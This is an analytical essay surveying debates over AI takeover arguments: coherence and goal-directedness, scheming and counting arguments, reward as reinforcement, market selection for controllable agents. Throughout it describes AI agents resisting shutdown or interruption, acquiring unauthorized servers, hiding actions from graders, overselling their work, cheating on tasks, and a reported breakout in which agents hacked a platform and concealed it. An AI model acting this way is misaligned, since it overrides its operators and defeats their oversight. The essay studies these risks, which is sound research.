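In a comment on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Dai argued that goal-directed agents offer economic efficiency "for free", while the alternatives have to achieve efficiency and safety at the same time. Dai feared that, under competitive pressure, these alternatives might end up approximating goal-directed agents anyway. For example, a company whose AI loses an hour each morning waiting for instructions can let it plan for two days at a time, then for a week.

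Dai also gave reasons other than speed for wanting goal-directed AI. An agent with a fixed goal could protect its owners' values from corruption or manipulation. Parties who distrust one another could jointly build an agent that verifiably represents a compromise between their aims. People might also prefer an AI with explicit values they can check to one that obeys a distant stranger. A corrigible agent is only as trustworthy as the person who can correct it, so the corrigibility that makes it safe for its owner may alarm everyone else. Dai was about equally pessimistic about both approaches.

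Shah mostly agreed about the advantages and called the point about efficiency significant. But he argued that any chance of causing a catastrophe makes a system less efficient, so a safer alternative needn't match it in everything else. He granted that people might underestimate the danger, or build the riskier system because they were in a race. He hoped researchers could convince everyone who mattered that the danger was real.

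The hope requires more than accurate beliefs, because a firm may not bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose a goal-directed agent would earn a company $200 million a year more than the best alternative but carries a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of doing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so society would be better off without the agent. But a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. It could agree with Shah about the risk and still profit from taking it. Shah's reply works better where likely failures hurt the company itself, or where governments make it pay for harm to others.

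### Coherence as a force

Shah's critics mostly accepted that his construction works but disagreed over how much it matters for the systems people will build. Ronny Fernandez argued in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to model it as maximizing expected utility. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that predicts it by printing "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that models the whole universe and works out which twitches maximize a specially designed function. A chess program passes because most people can best guess its next move by asking what would help it win.

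Shah replied that some of his relatives can best predict their laptops by treating the laptops as having goals, yet these relatives needn't fear a laptop takeover of the world. Fernandez also offered a version of the test based on the shortest program that predicts the system, which makes the result depend much less on what the observer knows. But another reader pointed out that using the test requires working out how the system behaves, and anyone who can do that can probably tell directly whether it would deceive people. Shah considered the proposal compatible with his own position because it bases the danger on goal-directedness rather than on utility maximization as such.

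Grace's more substantial reply is that a theorem that rules out no behavior can still make some kinds of behavior more likely than others. An agent's coherence depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, which don't change when an observer invents a utility function that makes it look coherent. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happily chatting. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second couple will probably resolve their argument and drive off.

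Grace also imagines an assistant program that shops for a gym membership. It accepts a basic one for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. Its owner ends up paying $6 a week for a membership that excludes the classes the upgrade was for. The program may have wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But if it wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it has a reason to change how it chooses, and so do its makers. Competition may also favor assistants that waste less.

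Grace suggests that such corrections usually leave a system with something like its original aims and less conflict between them. For example, a machine that values a red ball at anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones is more likely to settle on 12 than to start wanting something unrelated. Because it wastes less, it pushes the world more effectively in one direction, much as a company with a single chief executive gets further than one that rotates among three with different plans. Grace therefore sees a force toward goal-directed behavior but doesn't know how strong it is, given that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

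In the comments on Grace's post, the two came close to agreement. Shah explained that he objected to the idea that anything sufficiently intelligent must have goals, and had never meant to deny that a system with goals has reason to pursue them more consistently. Grace then distinguished systems that weakly have goals, meaning they have some drive toward something at least sometimes, from systems that strongly have goals, meaning they pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Coherence might move a system from weakly having goals to strongly having them. Shah agreed that this argument made sense but shared Grace's uncertainty about how strong it was. He still doubted that intelligence implies weak goals, and questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

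This exchange suggests that the two routes to the first premise can work together. Customers may want an agent that has some drive to finish a job, and developers may then make that drive more consistent to avoid wasted effort. An optimist who rejects the coherence argument as a proof that AI will have goals may still have to account for pressure toward coherence once people have built agents that have goals. The direction of these corrections depends on who makes them, though. The makers of the gym assistant would correct it to suit its owner, who may also value being able to cancel the whole errand.

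In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, broadly agreed with Shah but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it. Ngo later lost confidence in the paper's definitions, though not in its general conclusion. Replying to Grace, he argued that nobody had explained what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer. He compared expected utility to health points, the number that determines when a video game character dies. Health points resemble real health, and one could prove theorems about them, but an engineer who tried to design an artificial liver with as many as possible would learn nothing about cells or metabolism. Another commenter answered that such a score would still help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but thought that people who reason about the design of advanced AI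 in terms of utilities make the engineer's mistake. His objection weakens predictions that an agent will become a strict maximizer. It is less effective against the gym example, because anyone can see the waste there without a theory of utility.

### The missing theorem

Shah accepted that coherence arguments show a superintelligent system will look like an expected utility maximizer, but objected that this tells us nothing. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), posted under the initials EJT, the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem shows even that much. The coherence argument needs a theorem showing that any agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none.

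Thornley checked the theorems that people usually cite. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences meet the four standard conditions. It contains nothing about dominated strategies. The "Dutch book" results do concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem covers dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

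The weak point of the coherence argument is its assumption that preferences are complete. Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. For many people it wouldn't, so they have a gap in their preferences, which completeness rules out.

A trader might try to exploit this gap. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they lose a dollar. Thornley observes that they can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one they previously turned down. Under this rule, once they have given up the egg with the dollar, they refuse the egg without it and keep the album. If their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades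 on offer, the rule protects them from every money pump of this type and never makes them act against a preference.

Critics answered that an agent following this rule gradually fills in its preferences as it makes more choices. One of them argued that in an unpredictable world, the agent would have to complete its preferences in advance or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley replied that the agent can plan using its predictions of future trades, and that bad luck can also leave agents with complete preferences worse off than they might have been. Shah considered the missing assumption about completeness a harmless omission. Thornley disagreed because completeness is a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

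Shah's construction, which turns everything into a maximizer, is compatible with Thornley's account of agents that are not maximizers, because Shah was describing behavior and Thornley was describing preferences. Someone who watched the owner of the album trade could invent a utility function that fit every move, but the owner would still have no preference between the album and the egg.

If Thornley is right, the force that Grace describes can remove waste without turning an agent into a full maximizer, because an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still waste nothing. Thornley hopes to use such gaps for safety by training agents that lack a preference about when people shut them down. Such agents could be useful without having a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley doesn't claim that ordinary training will produce such agents. It may still produce maximizers, and agents that aren't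 maximizers can still be dangerous.

### What Shah accepts

In the same discussions in which he revised his view of reinforcement learning, Shah wrote that people were likely to build goal-directed agents, but he still held that theorems about expected utility did not support that prediction. He also denied that safety depends on avoiding goal-directed AI entirely. Because nobody knew how to replace it and the field was so intent on building it, he recommended work both on alternatives and on making goal-directed systems safe.

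Shah's later work has mostly treated goal-directed systems as a problem to manage. By December 2025 he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to an 80,000 Hours interview. He is the first author of the company's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which proposes to guard against misaligned AI by understanding why a system acts as it does, so that people can oversee it better, and by hardening the environments in which it acts. The plan leaves out agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealized agents, as not yet mature enough to rely on. Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview presents Shah as fairly optimistic. Shah expects people to see problems coming and to be able to work on them in advance, though he sees some risk that AI will behave differently once it is powerful enough to take over.

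Shah rejects the coherence argument and its conclusion that advanced AI must pursue goals. He does accept that it probably will, which is enough for a forecast that uses the first premise, and he made the economic case for this himself while criticizing the coherence argument. He can still argue about what kind of goals the agents will have and whether people can correct them, and his optimism depends on those questions.

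## Optimists who reject spontaneous scheming but worry about agents built on purpose

Many forecasts of AI takeover involve scheming, which means behaving well in training or under observation to pursue other goals later. Like Shah, Alex Turner, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized the old case for catastrophe, but they addressed an argument about training rather than one about rational choice. They argued in 2023 and 2024 that nobody had given a good reason to expect ordinary training to produce schemers by accident. Turner added that this argument did not cover AI that people deliberately train to act on its own.

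Turner used to be much more pessimistic. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* (2026), he said that in late 2021 he put the chance of doom at about 80 to 85 percent if people developed human-level AI. He began to reconsider in early 2022, after meeting Pope at Oregon State University and reading Pope's drafts.

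### The counting argument

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the six-premise version of the old argument, also wrote a report on scheming. One argument in the report is based on the number of goals a model could have. A model needs fairly specific goals to score well in training without scheming, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well during training helps it survive to pursue that goal later. There are therefore "more" possible schemers than non-schemers that score well, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

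Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, respond with a parallel argument that has a false conclusion. It concerns a neural network trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the training set in the experiment they cite contained 992 problems. A network could answer all of these correctly and give any answers to the other 99,999,008, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions would pass training. Nearly all of them would fail on new problems. By the counting argument, then, the network should not learn to add, but real networks do.

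Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. The internal settings of these bad networks were usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds, so bad networks aren't hard to reach. Ordinary training avoids them even though there are many, so their number is a poor guide to what it will produce.

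Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that he had always counted settings of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) rather than functions. Simpler functions correspond to more settings, so counting settings is compatible with networks learning to add. Turner (2024) answered in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a memo for a research retreat, that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to count the schemers in it. He reported that Hubinger agreed about the lack of understanding.

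A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay also objected that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so success in training can't show that a model has the intended goal. The same reader accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of danger if there are other reasons to think a model can't scheme deliberately. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether the model can already plan far ahead, an ability that developers of long-horizon agents are trying to create.

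Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The addition example removes one reason to expect scheming, but it can't support such a low figure by itself. They also argued, more briefly, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

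### What they left out

Turner's memo is about AIs that developers pretrain to predict text and then train with light RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Turner thought it implausible that developers could produce a schemer just by doing this with larger networks.

He listed four dangers that did worry him. People might add software that turns AIs into agents, then tell them to complete large projects. Competition might push firms to automate decisions throughout the economy. States might misuse AI. Power and wealth might become concentrated in opaque automated systems and their owners. The first two dangers resemble the economic argument for expecting agents, and none of the four requires an AI with a secret goal.

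Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 percent was for scheming that emerges spontaneously. They described the long-term behavior of "agent-GPT" setups, which run a language model in a loop, as a major open question.

Their earlier essay, *AI is easy to control*, put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes criticized it in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Belrose replied, without consulting Pope, that the 1 percent excluded "misuse" failures. Belrose also denied that their arguments depend on future AI resembling a language model. Belrose thinks the arguments apply as long as developers align an AI by directly adjusting its weights, rather than relying only on prompts or on incentives like those an employer offers a worker.

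| Writer | What they reject | What they grant or leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Turner, 2024 | That pretraining and light RLHF will eventually produce schemers | Excludes AI deliberately trained as an autonomous agent; worries about agents given large projects and about competitive pressure to automate decisions |
| Belrose and Pope, 2024 | That scheming is at all likely to emerge spontaneously | Leave open how agents built from language models behave over long periods, and which learned patterns prevail in unfamiliar situations |
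| Belrose, replying to Byrnes, 2023 | That easy control depends on AI resembling language models | Excludes misuse from the 1 percent estimate |

Turner comes closest to accepting the old argument's first premise, since he considered the pressure to automate strong enough to worry about. Belrose and Pope did not forecast in these texts how many agents firms would build. Their low estimates concern what happens inside a model during training, so they don't show how safe an economy full of agents would be.

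### Goals as summaries of behavior

Belrose and Pope distinguish two views of how AI systems come to have goals. According to "goal realism", a system has something like a slot for its goal and a separate engine for achieving whatever is in the slot. Behavior follows from the goal, so a brilliant planner with the wrong goal could do something terrible. According to "goal reductionism", which they favor, a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people describe these habits as a goal when that is a convenient summary.

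One of their reasons is that an engine able to serve any goal would be inefficient, because it would have to store information that is useless for its present task. Training a whole network for one kind of task also usually works better than assembling it from separate reusable parts, so they do not expect training to produce an engine with a separate slot for its goal.

They also argue that even if a system has an explicit internal target, the system as a whole may not pursue it. Their example is a hospital planner that prompts a language model for many possible plans for an operation, has a second model estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the planner considered enough plans, Belrose and Pope expect it would choose something silly, such as having the staff clean the operating room endlessly and never operate, rather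 than blackmailing the hospital's managers into canceling all surgery. The second model learned to recognize features of past plans, such as mentions of cleaning, and an extreme search finds plans full of those features.

The example gives a reason to doubt that such a planner would scheme, though a hospital that never performs surgery would still have a problem. The example depends on the second model scoring descriptions of plans. If developers instead rewarded the system for the results of carrying out each plan, endless cleaning would score badly and plans that worked would score well.

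Belrose and Pope borrow another example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection could not determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since snapping at either would feed it equally well. They reply that the question has no exact answer and doesn't need one. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training has the same task with AI. This makes alignment look much easier, as long as training resembles how people later use the system. Developers will find that resemblance harder to achieve for an agent that works for weeks on problems nobody anticipated.

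### Reward as reinforcement

Turner applied similar reasoning to reinforcement learning, and called Nick Bostrom's account of it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* nonsense. Bostrom had written that the method typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and that such a system would tend to seize control of the signal as it became more intelligent. Turner argued that in the most useful modern methods, reward controls how strongly training adjusts the network after an action, so an AI need not know about the reward or want it.

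A basic form of the update is

θ ← θ + *α* × *A* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, *α* for the step size, and π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the network takes action *a* in situation *s*. ∇ marks the direction to change the weights to make the action more likely. *A*, the advantage, is how much better the result was than expected. If *A* is positive, the network becomes more likely to take the action in similar situations, and if it is negative, less likely. Belrose and Pope describe such methods as a generalized form of imitation, in which the network imitates its own better attempts and learns to avoid its worse ones.

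Turner illustrated the difference with a boat-racing game in which an OpenAI system learned to drive in circles because training directly reinforced the circling. People often cite the game as a warning about AI that takes control of its own reward, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI would decide by itself to do that, which is a different behavior.

In the discussion of Turner's memo, one reader accepted the point for methods that only strengthen past actions but noted that other methods optimize for reward directly. AlphaGo, for example, searches through future moves for those likely to win. Turner considered humans the best evidence against his view, because human brains use a kind of reinforcement learning and people often care about something close to their own reward.

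### When a troublesome habit pays

Their theory is reassuring about secret goals that nobody rewarded, but it also implies that training will strengthen useful habits that earn reward. Suppose developers train an agent to process large data sets, and it reserves a spare server before starting 10 percent of its runs. It succeeds in 80 percent of those runs and 50 percent of the others, so its average success rate is 53 percent. Runs with a spare server beat this average by 27 percentage points, and runs without one fall 3 points short. By the update rule above, training will make the agent reserve spare servers more often.

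An agent can quickly pick up the habit of reserving a server. In a simple model, the chance of reserving one is a logistic function (an S-shaped curve) of a single adjustable number, and the step size is 1. About 45 average updates would raise the chance from 10 to 50 percent, and roughly as many again would raise it to 90 percent. The agent doesn't need a hidden goal or a desire for more computers at any point.

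An agent could learn to avoid interruption in the same way. If stopping to ask for permission causes it to miss deadlines, training will make the agent ask less often. If runs tend to fail when a person steps in, training will strengthen whatever behavior makes people less likely to step in.

This conclusion follows from Turner's account of reward and from Belrose and Pope's account of goals, though none of them drew it in these texts. Belrose and Pope write that if the training data illustrate the pursuit of a goal, people can usefully describe the resulting AI as pursuing a similar goal. When successful attempts at long tasks include gathering resources, the data illustrate that too. *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, likewise lists instrumentally convergent goals among the goals that training could give a future agent.

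In *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Pope raise an apparent objection to this. They argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, training would break up the plan, because the circuits behind it could be used to improve performance instead. That is plausible for a plot that contributes nothing to the task. But the habit of reserving servers does improve performance, so the same training will strengthen it.

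According to the theory, penalizing the habit will work if graders apply the penalties reliably. In the server example, a spare server adds 0.3 to the average score if success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A penalty of 0.4 removes that advantage only if graders catch more than three-quarters of unauthorized reservations, while a penalty of 1 requires them to catch only about a third. But if some ways of reserving servers are harder to spot than others, penalties will discourage the visible ones more, and the agent may learn habits that also hide what it has done.

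Some present systems show milder faults that fit this account. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, 2026) reports that AI systems oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check automatically. They also cheat fairly often when they work for a long time on very difficult tasks. Rewarding work that merely looks good would tend to produce these habits, but they could also have a different cause.

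### How far a habit extends

An agent trained in this way should learn habits similar to those that training rewarded, which are very different from an ambition to control every computer in the world. In one experiment raised in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. This unintended behavior was close to what training had rewarded, and moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected it.

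By the same logic, the data-processing agent might reserve more servers than it needs, or reserve them when nobody wants it to. But nothing in its training gives reason to expect that it would bribe officials to obtain a data center.

However, Belrose and Pope's own case against the counting argument makes this limit less certain. They argue that networks learn genuine patterns in their training data and apply them to new examples. If an agent trains on thousands of kinds of task, and acquiring more money, access or computing power helps with many of them, then "acquire more of what the task needs" is also a genuine pattern. A network might learn that one pattern instead of many unrelated habits. Even then, it would have learned to acquire things for a task within acceptable limits, since training rewarded that. A network that learned to add on 992 problems adds correctly on new ones. Likewise,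 an agent that learned to stop when the task was done should usually stop on new tasks.

The limit also assumes that the agent continues to act mainly from habit. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, expects advanced language models to reason about what their goals are. This would be a shift from habitual to goal-directed thinking, which can dramatically alter behavior in people and animals. An agent that concluded from its past behavior that it values resources might start seeking them in ways that no training episode had rewarded. Belrose and Pope allow that a self-aware AI might attribute goals to itself, but they insist that the behavior comes first. They don't explain what happens if the AI then uses those goals to plan.

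Some evidence suggests that rewarding a model for cheating can have wider effects. The blogger cormundus, in *On AI Alignment As It Stands*, discusses a study Anthropic published in November 2025, in which a model became misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in its training tasks. Such results count against the view that a bad habit stays close to the task where the model learned it, but they don't show that models develop open-ended ambitions.

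### Goals from training and goals from instructions

An agent can also have reason to gather resources because someone gave it an ambitious job. If a company tells an agent to cut the company's computing bill by a third within a week, the agent needs access to the company's accounts and has to keep running until the week is over. These intermediate goals follow from the goal the company supplied, so even an agent that acquired no goal of its own in training would have reason to pursue them.

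Turner wrote that there was no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk "even without being prompted towards a large-scale task", but he did worry about people giving them such tasks. He also quoted the AI researcher Stella Biderman, who expected an AI to try to take over the world because some malicious person would build one to do so.

Developers could test where an agent's resource-seeking comes from by changing its instructions. If an agent collects account passwords when told to lower a bill but collects nothing when told to proofread a letter, the instruction is the likely cause. If it collects passwords in both cases, the cause is probably its training. A firm can deal with a problem caused by instructions by restricting what people may ask for or by adding limits to the instruction. A problem caused by training would affect every customer, and developers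 would have to change how they reward the model.

The two causes can also reinforce each other. An agent that has learned to work around obstacles will do so most when it is given a job with many of them. The person assigning the job may intend no harm, which makes it unclear what Belrose's 1 percent estimate covers. A dictator who orders an AI to seize power is clearly misusing it, but a shipping company that tells its agent to win more contracts is using it for an ordinary purpose, even if the agent then breaks into a rival's computers. If cases like the shipping company's count as misuse, the estimate leaves out much of the danger that the economic argument predicts, and if they don't, it depends on agents rarely taking such harmful steps.

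### Whether easy control is enough

Byrnes argued that catastrophe would remain likely even if there were an easy technical way to control AI, because some people wouldn't use it. He imagined someone making an AI that wants something to happen in the world as strongly as a person might want to get out of debt. If this desire were stronger than the AI's habits of obedience, and the AI were capable enough, Byrnes expected it to escape human control permanently.

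Byrnes gave several reasons why people would build such an AI. Someone who badly wants better solar cells, victory in a war or a large fortune may decide that the best way to get it is to build an AI with the same goal. Others may think it wrong to create only servants with no aspirations of their own. Some will trust safeguards that don't work, and a few will be curious about what happens. He therefore expected a world with both well-supervised and out-of-control AIs, where the outcome would depend on regulation and on whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. He considered this very uncertain but did not think anyone could weigh it carefully and arrive at 1 percent.

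Belrose answered that the estimate did not cover these scenarios because it excluded misuse. Belrose was still optimistic, arguing that good people have more or less kept dangerous people under control for thousands of years, and that this is strong evidence that good AIs will be able to do the same with rogue ones. Belrose thought the evidence on attack and defense was mixed but weakly expected defenders to have the advantage, mainly because power would become more centralized.

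Other readers found the historical record less comforting, citing the transatlantic slave trade, the killing of Native Americans, and the conquistadors, who overthrew large states with small forces. Belrose's argument also requires the well-behaved AIs to be at least as strong as the rogue ones, but agents that accept fewer limits may earn more money and attract more investment. The protection Belrose relied on has dangers too. Turner's memo lists centralized power in opaque automated systems as something to fear.

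The two also disagreed about how much *AI is easy to control* covers. Byrnes wanted a commitment to disavow it if the most powerful AI turned out to be trained in a meaningfully different way from the language models of 2023. He expected a more brainlike AI that goes on learning as it works. If such a system reads the morning newspaper, its weights change, so earlier safety experiments were run on a slightly different system. Belrose proposed testing for this by letting the AI learn for a while in various environments and observing what happens. Belrose agreed that continuous learning is less stable, but said the instability would hurt the AI's abilities as well as its alignment.

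Belrose's reply means that no one can defend the 2023 essay against the server example by saying that its authors had only chatbots in mind. Developers adjust an agent's weights directly, so by Belrose's standard the essay's claims apply to agents too. Whether developers can control an agent then depends on what they reward during long tasks and how well they check the results.

### Training and opinion since 2024

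Even in 2024, some readers doubted that the best models fitted the memo's description. One commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* suspected that developers were already using quite a lot of reinforcement learning based on results in tasks such as coding, and wondered whether that was still "light". Another agreed with a point about the risk but put the probability closer to 5 percent than to 0.1 percent.

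Developers have since moved much further from Turner's recipe. Companies such as OpenAI and Cursor have come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning that trains models to get results on tasks, which is close to the deliberate training that Turner excluded. His claim about pretraining and light RLHF may still be correct, but companies no longer make their leading models with those methods alone.

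Hubinger had already considered this kind of training the greater danger. In a talk at the start of 2024, recalled in his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he put the chance that larger pretrained models alone would lead to catastrophic misalignment at 5 to 10 percent. He put it at 20 to 25 percent for large amounts of reinforcement learning based on the results of long tasks that affect the world. Hubinger and Turner disagreed sharply about the counting argument, but both treated AI trained to act over long periods as a separate case.

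Turner has since become much more worried. He resigned from Google DeepMind in July 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) describes his campaign inside the company against unrestricted military work, an example of the state misuse he had feared in 2024. In the interview with Shapira the following month, he put his probability of doom at 25 percent. He thought technical alignment had gone "super awesome", but he would not call the way companies were developing AI safe.

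At a conference in New Delhi in October, Turner went further and estimated a one-in-three chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years without anyone instructing it to, according to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) reported the same fraction for a wider set of outcomes, including a catastrophic derailment of civilization, and said Turner called the estimate an intuitive judgment. By either account, he no longer counts as an optimist who thinks takeover unlikely.

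His explanation has more in common with the 2024 memo than one would expect from the number. He compared AI agents to gig workers, who receive a task and set about completing it. According to NDTV's Hindi report of the event, he said the danger lies in agents rather than chatbots, because agents may go to any length to meet a target. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* (2026), also from NDTV, he predicted that AIs would get better at strategic thinking if people gave them tasks like running a company. These warnings are compatible with his earlier doubts that models would turn dangerous without a large task, because an agent can do unrequested harm while working on a task it was given.

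Turner also had new evidence. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that investigators found that a larger group of about 1,200 agents had coordinated secretly, and that many had tried to hide what they had done. Turner said one reason safety researchers were leaving the leading companies was that agents had hacked real businesses without being asked to.

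Pope's more recent views are harder to establish. He debated Shapira in October 2023, before most of this change in training, and Shapira has released the debate as a podcast, *AI Alignment Is Solved*. Turner still believes trustworthy AI is a solvable scientific problem. He wants governments to license and slow the largest training runs while smaller companies continue to build practical applications.

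## Optimists who say the market will select for obedient agents

Turner worried that competition would push firms to automate decisions throughout the economy. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize to speed this up. The company builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI. Its launch announcement, which the blogger Zvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, gave its aim as "the full automation of the economy". The founders don't expect automation to end in an AI takeover. Neither do the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the economy over decades and people to stay in charge of it. Both groups think that demand for useful agents includes demand for agents people can control.

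### Agents as an inevitable product

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) conclude that nobody can really choose between building agents that do whole jobs and building tools that help people do them. In their example of cleaning rooms, a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm makes a cleaner faster, but someone still has to be in the room. Robots that work alone remove that limit, so a manufacturer could build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms at once. Unlike Gwern's bottleneck argument, which was about speed, this one is about how many jobs can be done at the same time.

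The founders expect attempts to refuse such a technology to fail. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas were close substitutes, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The founders don't consider human cloning a counterexample, because it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage, while AI would do so immediately.

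Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, rejects this determinism in *Technocalvinism*. Unger and Narayanan (2026) also reject it in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, though they grant that economic incentives partly explain why AI research leans toward replacing workers. A system that replaces a manager or a scientist needs a long planning horizon, unlike a robot that cleans one room. The founders therefore fully accept and welcome the old argument's first premise.

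### Faults that people can see and fix

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) explain why this prospect doesn't frighten them. They are answering Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that developers can't tell from an AI's training what it will want, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream.

The founders think this comparison fails because natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, acts directly on every connection in the network. They consider it closer to how a child learns, and they think developers do get what they train for. A child who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest, for example, will very probably condemn it too.

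Optimists also cite OpenAI's models, which became much better at following instructions from GPT-1 to GPT-5. OpenAI released its models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions, much as manufacturers made cars and planes safer. The company's founders don't credit the improvement to any great discovery about alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this method works only while the AI is too weak to win a fight. Once it could win, every safeguard would have to work the first time. The founders deny that there is such a sharp boundary. They argue that nobody could easily switch Microsoft off or control it like a simple tool, yet it can't easily take over the world. They expect AIs to enter the same middle range, where AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and people to use that period to find and correct problems.

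The comparison shows that power comes in degrees. It is weaker evidence that people will still be able to correct an AI at every degree of power, because an AI that can sometimes resist control can sometimes resist correction. Microsoft's employees help restrain it because they can refuse an order or speak to a reporter, and a company that had automated all its jobs would lose that restraint.

The middle period also has to last long enough for people to learn from it, and Erdil is not certain that it will. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion (a burst of progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert) before 2029 at around 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

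The founders also examined the bad behavior that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence of alien drives, such as blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot's antisemitism. They found all of it rare and recognizably human. One reader replied that this isn't very reassuring, because even a single superintelligent human would probably be dangerous. The reader has a point, since instrumental convergence also applies to ordinary human aims.

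### Control as a selling point

Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on training. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They deny that a capable system must become a powerful one, because organizations decide how much power to give it. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. It would never be put in charge of anything important, since firms give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less critical work.

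Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI agents without approving every action. Like Gwern, they think a person who had to approve everything would either start approving actions without scrutiny or lose out to a faster, less safe competitor. A firm can instead audit an agent periodically, monitor it and step in when it behaves oddly, give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, or install a circuit breaker that stops it automatically. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, just as factory workers who once made things by hand now largely supervise machines. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using.

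Narayanan cited software engineering as evidence in a July 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI now writes most of the code, but people still do the first and last parts, which have grown to fill the time saved. Mounk wondered whether companies built around AI from the start might automate those parts too. The 2025 essay had described letting AI do larger tasks from end to end as an "ever-present temptation" and predicted that the resulting risks would restrain firms.

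### What a shortcut is worth to the buyer

Both groups make roughly the same argument. A company buys an agent to get work done, and doesn't want it to spend money without approval, take over computers it has no right to use, or resist being turned off. An agent that does these things will lose sales to one that doesn't. So even if instrumental convergence gives agents a reason to seek power, developers will remove any sign of power-seeking or go out of business.

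Suppose a forbidden shortcut earns the buyer an extra *g* dollars a month, but has a probability *p* of causing damage worth *H*. If the buyer expects to pay a share *s* of the damage, it will prefer the obedient agent when

*s* × *p* × *H* > *g*.

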